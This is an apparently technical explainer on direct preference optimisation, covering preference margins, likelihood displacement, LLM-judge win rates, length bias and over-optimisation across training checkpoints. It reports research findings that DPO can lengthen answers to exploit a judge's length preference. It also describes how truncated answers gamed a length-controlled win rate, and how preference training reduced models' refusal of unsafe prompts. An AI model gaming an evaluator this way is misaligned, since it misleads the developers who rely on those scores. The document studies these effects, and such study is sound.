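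When the validation loss starts to rise, it helps to check the accuracy curve. If accuracy is falling, the policy is ranking more held-out pairs incorrectly. If accuracy is flat, a histogram of the individual margins will show whether a few large negative ones are causing the increase.

### Different ways to reach the same margin

With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened by 10. Many combinations of changes would do that:

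- The chosen answer gains 6 and the rejected answer loses 4.
- The chosen answer stays where it was and the rejected answer loses 10.
- The chosen answer loses 15 and the rejected answer loses 25.

All of these cases give the same loss, the same weight in the next update and the same contribution to reward accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes that accuracy reflects the ratio between the answers, even if both have lost probability.

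Mouiche and Bahi measured these movements in the small model Pythia-410M after training it on HH-RLHF with several methods. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the supervised model, so its margins have not been multiplied by beta.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended supervised fine-tuning | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
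| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

With standard DPO, the log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35 and that of the chosen answers fell by 11.90, which makes a chosen answer about 150,000 times less likely than before. The log-probability of the model's single most likely outputs rose by 5.85. Researchers call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect.

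The last three rows have similar margins but very different effects on the chosen answers. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's own method, multiplies the rejected answer's part of the loss by a factor that shrinks once the average probability of that answer's tokens falls below about 10%, so training mostly stops pushing down text that is already very unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi's results for their own method on a 410-million-parameter model aren't strong evidence that it is the best fix, but the comparison shows that a smaller margin can go with less damage to the rest of the distribution.

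The sign of the chosen reward helps tell these cases apart. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), it was a better guide to choosing a checkpoint than margin or accuracy.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO training often lowers the loss while making the chosen answers less likely on average, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fall on test pairs.

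The harm from displacement depends on which answers gain the probability that the chosen answer loses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, as a paraphrase of it would be, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is benign. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

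#### How a preference for "No" can produce "Yes"

A language model represents the text so far as a vector and each possible next token as another vector. The better the two match, the more likely the token is. In Razin and colleagues' theory, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

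A toy version has one feature, strength of negation, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it towards weaker negation. If it starts with probabilities of 80% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", a move of one unit changes them to 51%, 2% and 47%. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8 to about 22, so the margin is positive and reward accuracy is 100%, but the model is now almost as likely to answer "Yes" as "No".

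#### Which pairs cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

where the first term measures how well the two sums align. A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the group trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement exactly. Chosen answers lost probability in the high-scoring sets and gained it in the low-scoring ones.

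Edit distance, which measures how much the wording of the two answers differs, did not predict displacement. *DPO-Shift* attributes displacement to the two answers having similar meanings, which fits the CHES result better than similar wording does. Displacement therefore depends partly on the dataset, and a developer can compute CHES scores before training starts.

The most worrying result is that training models to refuse unsafe prompts can make them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two models generate pairs of answers to unsafe prompts, then used DPO to teach each model to prefer refusing. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. Training on only the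 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores avoided these drops.

These pairs were unusually alike, so the result shouldn't be taken as typical of DPO. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests displacement is usually benign in that setting. A falling chosen reward is a reason to read some of the policy's new answers, but it doesn't prove that they are worse.

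### Margin growth and task performance

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss can keep the chosen reward steady, but it doesn't stop the margin from growing. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO with a beta of 0.5 and such a term. Across eight seeds, the chosen reward stayed close to zero, and at least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. The added term probably explains the flat chosen reward, although Yuan did not run a comparison without it.

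The final margin was about 7, which is very large for a length-normalised reward. The average token of a rejected answer had become about a million times less likely. Held-out pairs had almost the same margin as training pairs, so memorisation cannot explain its size.

That margin of 7 comes from the compressed 4-bit version of the model that Yuan used for training. When Yuan added the same trained weights to the uncompressed 16-bit model, the margin was only about 3. Precision also affected which pairs looked easiest. In 4-bit, pairs about writing style had a mean margin of 8.1 and pairs about choosing the right software tool had 4.9. In 16-bit, the style pairs had 2.5 and the tool pairs had 4.0. Margins from different checkpoints are comparable only at the same precision.

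Yuan also tested three skills before and after DPO:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Accuracy on the third task fell to 85.2% at a margin of 0.75 and 58.7% at a margin of about 3, then recovered slightly even as the margin more than doubled. At a margin of about 3, nearly 20% of the outputs were labels the model had invented rather than valid categories. By the end of training, that share had halved, but the model was choosing the wrong valid category more often.

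One possible explanation is the format of the training data. Most of the chosen answers were long passages of analysis, but the third task requires a single label. Yuan notes that the results fit this explanation but that three tasks are too few to establish it. The study also can't separate the effect of margin growth from that of the supervised term, since both changed the same weights. Some of the early loss may also come from starting at the full learning rate. For early stopping, the timing matters more than the cause. A developer who waited for the margin to look extreme would have noticed the problem only after most of the damage was done, and one who tested only field extraction would also have missed most of it.

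### Training towards a fixed margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, replaces the log-sigmoid loss with a squared one in order to bound the margin. If $\Delta$ is the margin before multiplication by beta, the loss for a pair has the form

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=(\Delta-c)^2$$

where the target $c$ depends on the regularisation strength that the developer sets. With a target of 10, training widens a gap of 4, leaves a gap of 10 alone and narrows a gap of 13. DPO would go on widening all of them.

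A margin curve can therefore level off for different reasons under IPO and DPO. Under IPO, a plateau is expected once the margin reaches its target. The DPO loss has no such target, so a plateau more likely comes from a falling learning rate, or from margin increases on some pairs cancelling decreases on others.

A fixed target limits the gap between the two answers but not the probability of either one, so both probabilities can still fall until the gap reaches $c$. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO as well. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, the chosen answers also lost probability under IPO, though far less than under DPO.

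## How the judge's win rate is measured and where it errs

A win rate measures the answers the policy writes, so it is closer to what users care about than reward accuracy or preference margin. But it is noisy when measured on a few hundred prompts, and judges have biases, including a preference for long answers, which DPO tends to produce.

### One evaluation, step by step

To get a win rate for one checkpoint, a developer can go through six steps:

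1. Choose prompts that resemble real use and do not appear in the training data.
2. Generate one answer per prompt. The temperature sets how random the generation is. *RainbowPO* (2024) used 0.7 and *RLBFF* (2025) used 0.6. Every checkpoint needs the same temperature and the same length limit.
3. Choose an opponent and collect its answers to the same prompts. One set of opponent answers serves for every checkpoint.
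4. Show the judge each prompt with both answers, once with the policy's answer first and once with it second.
5. Score each verdict as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does.
6. Average the two scores for each prompt, then average over prompts.

Suppose there are four prompts, each judged in both orders. The policy wins twice on the first, wins once and loses once on the second, ties once and loses once on the third, and loses twice on the fourth. The prompt scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the win rate is 44%.

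Public benchmarks set most of these choices. The table shows the protocols for four common benchmarks, as listed in *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for reproducing such evaluations.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Default judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability that the policy's answer is better |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels, both orders |
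| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Five levels, adjusted for style |
| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn | None by default | GPT-4 | Grade from 1 to 10 |

Benchmarks compute their scores differently, so the results are not interchangeable. MT-Bench's default result is an average grade, not a win rate. AlpacaEval shows the judge each pair of responses in one random order, which prevents a systematic advantage from position but leaves more noise than showing both orders. Arena-Hard has the judge write its own solution first, and a heavy defeat lowers the policy's score more than a narrow one.

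Using the judge's probabilities, as AlpacaEval 2 does, tends to work better than taking its most likely verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found this in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded answers separately on a nine-point scale, its most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs. Averaging over its grade probabilities picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. This could help when comparing neighbouring checkpoints, whose answers are often close in quality.

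The judge has to stay the same for win rates to be comparable. *LSC-DPO* (2026), a study of a DPO variant, left Arena-Hard out of its main results because earlier papers had used a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge that was no longer available to its authors. If the judge changes, a developer who has saved every checkpoint's answers can have the new judge rescore them all.

### What the opponent makes the number mean

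The starting checkpoint is the most natural opponent for a single run. A win rate of 50% against it means that training has made no difference that the judge can detect, and anything higher is an improvement. If training goes well, though, the policy may soon win on most prompts, which makes later checkpoints harder to tell apart.

A strong fixed opponent makes results comparable between runs and papers, but a small policy loses to it on most prompts at every checkpoint. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 22 opponents on Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the opponent, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average, compared with 61% with o3-mini.

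The choice of opponent also changed how well the judge's rankings matched human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. With Qwen3 32B as the opponent, the judge and the voters put about 79% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.58). With o3, they agreed on about 66% (0.32). Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that choosing an opponent matters about as much as choosing a judge, and they recommend an opponent of medium strength.

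The third common opponent is the dataset's own preferred answer. It is already written, and a win rate above 50% means the judge prefers the policy's answers to the examples the policy was trained on. This result is more impressive on some datasets than on others. In HH-RLHF, the preferred replies average only 80 tokens, so a judge biased toward long answers will favour almost any policy that writes more.

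When only two or three candidate checkpoints remain, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing them directly with each other. Judges' preferences are not always transitive, so a checkpoint can have a higher win rate than its rival against an outside opponent and still lose to that rival head to head.

### Why small differences are often noise

Without ties, a win rate has the same standard-error formula as reward accuracy. At a 50% win rate, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points on 500 prompts and 1.8 on 805. The 95% intervals are about ±4.4 and ±3.5 points, so a checkpoint at 52% could easily be no better than one at 50%.

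Published intervals are sometimes narrower. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives about ±2.3 points for a model at 51.3% on Arena-Hard's 500 hard prompts. Ties and averaging over the two response orders reduce the noise, but 1,000 verdicts on 500 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations, and treating them as such makes the interval too narrow.

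Scoring both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the error, as it does for reward accuracy on shared pairs. If two checkpoints have similar win rates and different results on a share $d$ of $N$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/N}$:

| Comparison on 500 prompts | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each checkpoint | 3.2 points |
| Shared prompts, different results on 20% | 2.0 points |
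| Shared prompts, different results on 10% | 1.4 points |

Even with 20% disagreement, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if the gap is at least about 5 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for comparisons between different models. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts where the two models' results differ, detecting the difference takes 617 such prompts. That requires between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard v2.0.

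Some of the difference in win rate between checkpoints comes from randomness in generating the answers. A developer can estimate how much by sampling a second set of answers from one checkpoint and comparing the two win rates. Because both sets come from the same checkpoint, any gap between them is noise. Picking the highest win rate among many checkpoints adds a separate upward error.

### Position, self-preference and style

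Judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct did this on 76% of pairs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs, in which one model had written both answers. Answers from two checkpoints of the same run are probably just as hard to rank.

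Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders stops position bias from favouring either side. If a judge always picks the first answer, each prompt scores 0.5 and the win rate is 50%, but these verdicts don't measure quality. Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16% by having the judge write its own criteria for each question before comparing answers.

Self-preference is harder to remove. *RLBFF* cites Arena-Hard v2.0 results in which the seven models that GPT-4.1 rated highest all came from OpenAI, its own developer. GPT-4.1 placed Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although Chatbot Arena ranked them 1st and 34th in September 2025. However, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, and that three judges from different companies ranked five models in the same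 order.

A judge's constant preference for another company's models would affect all checkpoints in a DPO run alike. Bias is a greater risk when the judge or a closely related model wrote the chosen answers, because training then moves the policy towards the judge's own style, and this alone may raise the win rate.

Detail and formatting also affect the score. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 44.5 on Arena-Hard, 53.5 when asked for more detailed answers, and 37.5 when asked to avoid markdown formatting. The request for detail raised the score even though the judge's instructions, as reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), call for answers that are "clear and not verbose or excessive". After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed version scored slightly below the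 ordinary one.

People share some of these preferences. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, found that rankings based on human votes also shifted noticeably after the same kind of adjustment. So a judge can agree closely with human voters partly because both favor the same surface features.

Experts may be less susceptible to length bias. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The researchers who judged them showed no significant preference for length, while Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly preferred longer answers. Telling the models to ignore length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged. Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically to compare answers, had almost no length preference, so the bias varies a lot between model judges.

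### Length

#### How DPO lengthens answers

In most preference datasets, the chosen answers are slightly longer than the rejected ones, and DPO can amplify that difference far beyond what is in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in HH-RLHF, compared with 38 and 35 in the Reddit dataset. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower beta gave longer answers.

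The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the policy generated. Metrics computed on dataset pairs therefore did not show the length bias in the policy's own output.

Park and colleagues also followed one HH-RLHF run for two epochs, using GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Within the first 10% of the first epoch, answers had become almost twice as long as the supervised model's. The win rate had also peaked by then, though length and KL divergence kept rising.

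They compared this run with one that used a length penalty. For a pair with margin $m$ and answer lengths $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$, the modified loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the value inside the brackets. The pair's starting weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.27, so training learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won.

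The penalised run improved steadily. After two epochs it had a higher win rate than the standard run, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues conclude that standard DPO peaks early because it quickly learns to exploit the judge's bias towards longer answers, then fails to learn subtler features.

The judge's preference for longer answers explains the fast rise in win rate well, but it explains the plateau less well. If the judge kept rewarding length, the win rate should have kept rising as answers grew, unless extra length eventually stopped helping or the answers got worse in other ways. Each win rate in the experiment is also based on only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

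Later work by an overlapping group suggests that length is only part of the problem. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues applied the same penalty to a Pythia 2.8B model trained on Reddit summaries, and the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The penalty may have made over-optimisation worse, and at low KL divergence the penalised model did worse than the standard one. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models than in larger ones.

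These experiments used small models and data from before 2024, so the doubling in length may not occur in current models. Other variants of DPO can limit the growth. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than standard DPO's, with better performance. *LSC-DPO* still uses a length-controlled win rate as its main AlpacaEval metric because preference training can lengthen answers.

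#### Length-controlled win rates

A length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if the policy's and the opponent's answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation,

$$P(\text{policy wins on prompt }x)=\sigma\!\left(a+b\,\tanh\!\frac{\Delta L}{s}+d_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's overall strength relative to the opponent, and $d_x$ adjusts for prompt difficulty. $\Delta L$ is the policy's answer length minus the opponent's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts, and $b$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on the length difference. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, one sets $\Delta L$ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over prompts.

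For example, suppose a policy is exactly as good as its opponent, with $a$ and $d_x$ at zero and $b$ at 0.6. If its answers are one standard deviation longer, the predicted raw win rate is 61%, while the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

On AlpacaEval, the length correction removes most of the effect of asking for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% with a prompt for concise answers to 64.3% with a prompt for detailed ones, but the length-controlled range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction can also reverse a ranking. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the opponent's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, with much shorter answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

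The regression that corrects for length can't distinguish padding from useful extra content, such as a proof step that a shorter answer omits. It also needs answers of comparable length. If nearly all of a late checkpoint's answers are longer than the opponent's, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation. The correction can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A safeguard in the regression lowered the length-controlled rate only to 12.2%.

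Arena-Hard's style control extends the idea to headings, bold text and lists. *RLBFF* did not use it, reporting that the way it is calculated makes the scores impossible to reproduce. For checkpoint selection, it makes sense to plot the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the mean answer length together. If the raw win rate rises with length while the controlled one stays flat, the apparent improvement probably comes mostly from longer answers.

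### What an unbiased judge would still miss

Even an unbiased judge has only the text it is given, so it cannot run a program, open a cited paper or check whether a user's problem went away. In the comparisons that Hou and colleagues studied, the human annotators had access to the cited sources and the language models did not, yet the models gave more weight than people did to how varied an answer's citations were. A policy could therefore win more comparisons by citing more varied papers, even if they don't support its claims.

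Reference answers help when a question has a checkable solution, and *RLBFF* gave one of its judges human-verified references for code and mathematics. Direct tests are even better. For example, an exact-match test can easily count the invented category labels in Yuan's experiment, but a benchmark of general chat prompts would not include that task.

Testing safety also requires its own prompts, because a benchmark without unsafe requests would miss the falling refusal rates that Razin and colleagues observed. AlpacaEval's developers warn that it does not measure the risks a model could pose, that its simple instructions may not represent advanced use, and that it should not be used to decide whether to release a model.

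Most win rates also cover only the first reply. Li and colleagues removed multi-turn conversations when they built Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench includes follow-up questions but has only 80 conversations. A policy that asks a good clarifying question may lose to one that guesses what the user wants, even if the question would have saved the user several messages. A win rate based on single replies also doesn't measure whether a policy keeps track of earlier instructions or corrects its own mistakes.

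### Agreement with people

The case for using language models as judges is strongest when the alternative is a single human rater. AlpacaEval's validation data has four human preferences for each of about 650 pairs of answers. Its GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, while an individual person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. The judge cost about $14 per thousand comparisons, against $300 for people. On MT-Bench pairs where all human raters agreed, Wang and colleagues measured 86% to 87% accuracy for GPT-4o when it compared both answers in one prompt. That figure excludes more than a third of the pairs, presumably the hardest ones.

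Human judgments are also inconsistent. They failed Feng and colleagues' consistency test on complex tasks about a third of the time, more often than the best language models did on difficult pairs. Low agreement between a judge and one person therefore does not prove that the judge is wrong.

In the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4's repeated verdicts on the same pair varied much less than verdicts from different people, but its most common verdict still differed from the most common human one on about 28% of pairs. The true disagreement rate is probably somewhat lower, because four human votes don't always identify the majority view. Asking the judge again mostly repeats its mistakes, so it reduces error less than adding human raters, whose individual quirks average out.

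Agreement on rankings looks higher in older results than in recent ones. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared 20 models on Arena-Hard and got a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with Chatbot Arena, which means about 90% of model pairs were in the same order. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues got an average of 0.48, or about 74% of pairs, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and newer models. The two studies used different judges, prompts and models, so the drop doesn't show that judges have become worse. Part of it is probably because the newer models are closer in quality.

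Checkpoints from one DPO run are likely to be even closer, and a high correlation across unrelated models is weak evidence that a judge can rank them correctly. But many of a judge's biases cancel when both checkpoints write in the same style and are compared against the same opponent. Length bias is an exception, because response length can change throughout training. A second judge from another developer is an easy way to check the result, and a small set of human comparisons is most informative on the prompts where the two checkpoints received different verdicts.

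## Whether win rate follows accuracy and margin during a run

Early in a DPO run, win rate usually rises along with accuracy and margin. Later, it often levels off or falls while accuracy and margin keep growing. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published in 2024. Rafailov and colleagues compared many runs that differed in model size, loss and beta, and Chen and colleagues followed one run closely. Shi, Land and colleagues tracked two larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

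| | Rafailov and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Pythia 2.8B | Command R 7B and 35B |
| Preference pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogues | UltraFeedback and a private dataset |
| Losses | DPO, IPO, SLiC | DPO and a variant of it | DPO, IPO, hinge |
| Off-policy metric | Reward accuracy, loss | Ranking accuracy, loss | Gap in log-probability |
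| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | A private reward model |
| Opponent | The dataset's summaries | The reference model | GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models |
| Test prompts | 256 | 500 | 433 |

SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening a pair's margin once that margin passes a set value. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the Pythia models were weak even in 2024, so the timing of the peaks may not carry over to current models.

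### Runs that peaked after a quarter of the data

Rafailov and colleagues trained models in 63 configurations, combining three model sizes, three losses and seven values of beta. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's own summaries, in random order.

Policies with very low KL divergence from the reference model improved little in win rate, and those with the highest KL divergence had lower win rates than those in between.

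The same pattern appeared within individual runs. With loose limits on KL divergence, most runs reached their best win rate after about 25% of the data and then got worse, while KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. Each run had only four intermediate checkpoints, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later.

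Larger models over-optimised less. The 1B model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues also found over-optimisation in the newer Gemma 2 2B on the HH-RLHF dialogues, so the problem isn't specific to Pythia or to summarisation.

### The over-optimisation curve

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from earlier work on classic RLHF:

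$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

In the earlier work, $R$ was the score from a trusted reward model. Here the win rate replaces that score. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the data, and $b$ is unrelated to DPO's beta. $R$ is zero when the policy equals the reference model, so it is easiest to read as a gain over the starting point.

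When $d$ is small, the gain rises steeply. As $d$ grows, the term $b\log d$ takes away more and more of each further step. Setting the derivative $a-b\log d-b$ to zero gives the location and height of the peak:

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

The gain returns to zero at $e$ times the best distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose the best checkpoint has a KL divergence of 9 and a gain of 15 percentage points. Then $b$ is 5, $a$ is about 10.5, and the curve runs as follows:

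| KL divergence | Gain in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 15.0 |
| 16 | 14.2 |
| 25 | 12.2 |
| 49 | 5.3 |

The win-rate curve is flat near its peak. Any checkpoint with a KL divergence between 4 and 16 is within one point of the best, well below the standard error of about 3 points on 256 prompts. An experiment of this size therefore can't locate the peak precisely, but stopping slightly before or after it barely lowers the win rate. The larger loss comes from training far past the peak.

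The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve, but not this formula over the quadratic in $d$. The constants also change with the model and the data, so a developer would need win rates from both sides of the peak to fit them, and by then the peak is already visible.

### Reward accuracy across the same runs

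Rafailov and colleagues also plotted each policy's win rate against its reward accuracy. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size. Larger models ranked pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries, but within any one size, accuracy and win rate had no discernible relationship. The loss did not predict win rate any better than accuracy did.

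Sampling noise probably hid part of any real relationship. The accuracies and win rates both come from 256 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true accuracies within one model size had a standard deviation of 3 points and the true win rates one of 6, independent noise of that size would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.63. The actual reduction was probably smaller, because every policy faced the same prompts and some of the noise cancels. A modest relationship could still have gone unnoticed, but one strong enough to be useful for picking checkpoints should have been visible.

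### One run, followed closely

Chen and colleagues studied one DPO run of Pythia 2.8B, from the start to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. GPT-4, in AlpacaEval's configuration, compared 500 of the policy's answers with the reference model's.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, then ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still decreasing at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting, and stopping at the lowest validation loss would have kept a checkpoint from after the win rate's peak. They used prompts from the training data for the main plots and repeated the measurements on the test set.

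The gain in ranking accuracy was modest. Reward accuracy would probably have diverged from the win rate too, but the published curves don't include it. With 500 answers per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

#### Changing the weight of the reference model

The second experiment tested whether closeness to the reference model matters. For each pair, let $c$ again be the strength of the reference model's preference for the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues multiplied it by a factor $\gamma$:

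$$\mathcal L^{\gamma}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}+\gamma c\right]\right)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives standard DPO, while setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss, so training only makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Larger values make a wrong ranking harder to fix, because the loss must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$ or below before the policy ranks the pair correctly. For pair B in the worked example, where $c$ is 20 and beta is 0.1, that threshold is 0.693 at $\gamma=0$, 0.127 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.018 at $\gamma=2$.

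The group trained models with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and compared the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, slightly above its value in standard DPO.

Nine models are a small sample, and each minimised a different loss, so this comparison is weaker evidence about checkpoint selection than the single run. In both experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate increased together while the policy's weights were still close to their starting values. Distance in weights isn't the same as KL divergence, so a safe distance from one study can't be converted into a limit for the other.

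### Larger models and a reward model as judge

Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models with six settings of the main hyperparameter for each loss. They measured progress every 50 steps.

#### What they measured

The judge was a reward model that scores one answer at a time. If the policy's answer scores $r_v$ and the competitor's scores $r_c$, the win probability is

$$P_{\mathrm{win}}=\sigma(r_v-r_c)$$

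and the reported figure covers all 433 prompts. Unlike a win rate, this takes account of how decisive each win is. If a policy scores 0.1 higher than its competitor on 90% of prompts and 5 lower on the rest, its win rate is 90% but its average win probability is only 47%. A few very bad answers can therefore pull the measure down.

The off-policy metric was the gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected answers. Unlike the preference margin, it leaves out the reference model. For averages over a fixed set of pairs, this only shifts the curve by a constant, because the reference model doesn't change during the run.

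The worked example shows this with summed log-probabilities. The reference model's gaps on pairs A, B and C are −10, −20 and 5, which average −8.33. The policy's gaps are 7, −10 and 3, which average 0. The average gap rose by 8.33, and multiplying that by a beta of 0.1 gives the mean preference margin of 0.83. The more important difference in this study is that it divides by length, which gives every answer equal weight however long it is.

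#### What they found

The runs with the largest gaps did not have the best win probabilities. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with falling win probability, especially after about 1,000 steps, which is about halfway through the 62,600 UltraFeedback pairs at a batch size of 32. The 35B model behaved similarly on the private dataset.

Shi and colleagues also mapped win probability against the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The best checkpoints were often in the middle of the range, rather than where chosen answers had the highest values and rejected answers the lowest, so a wider gap did not always help.

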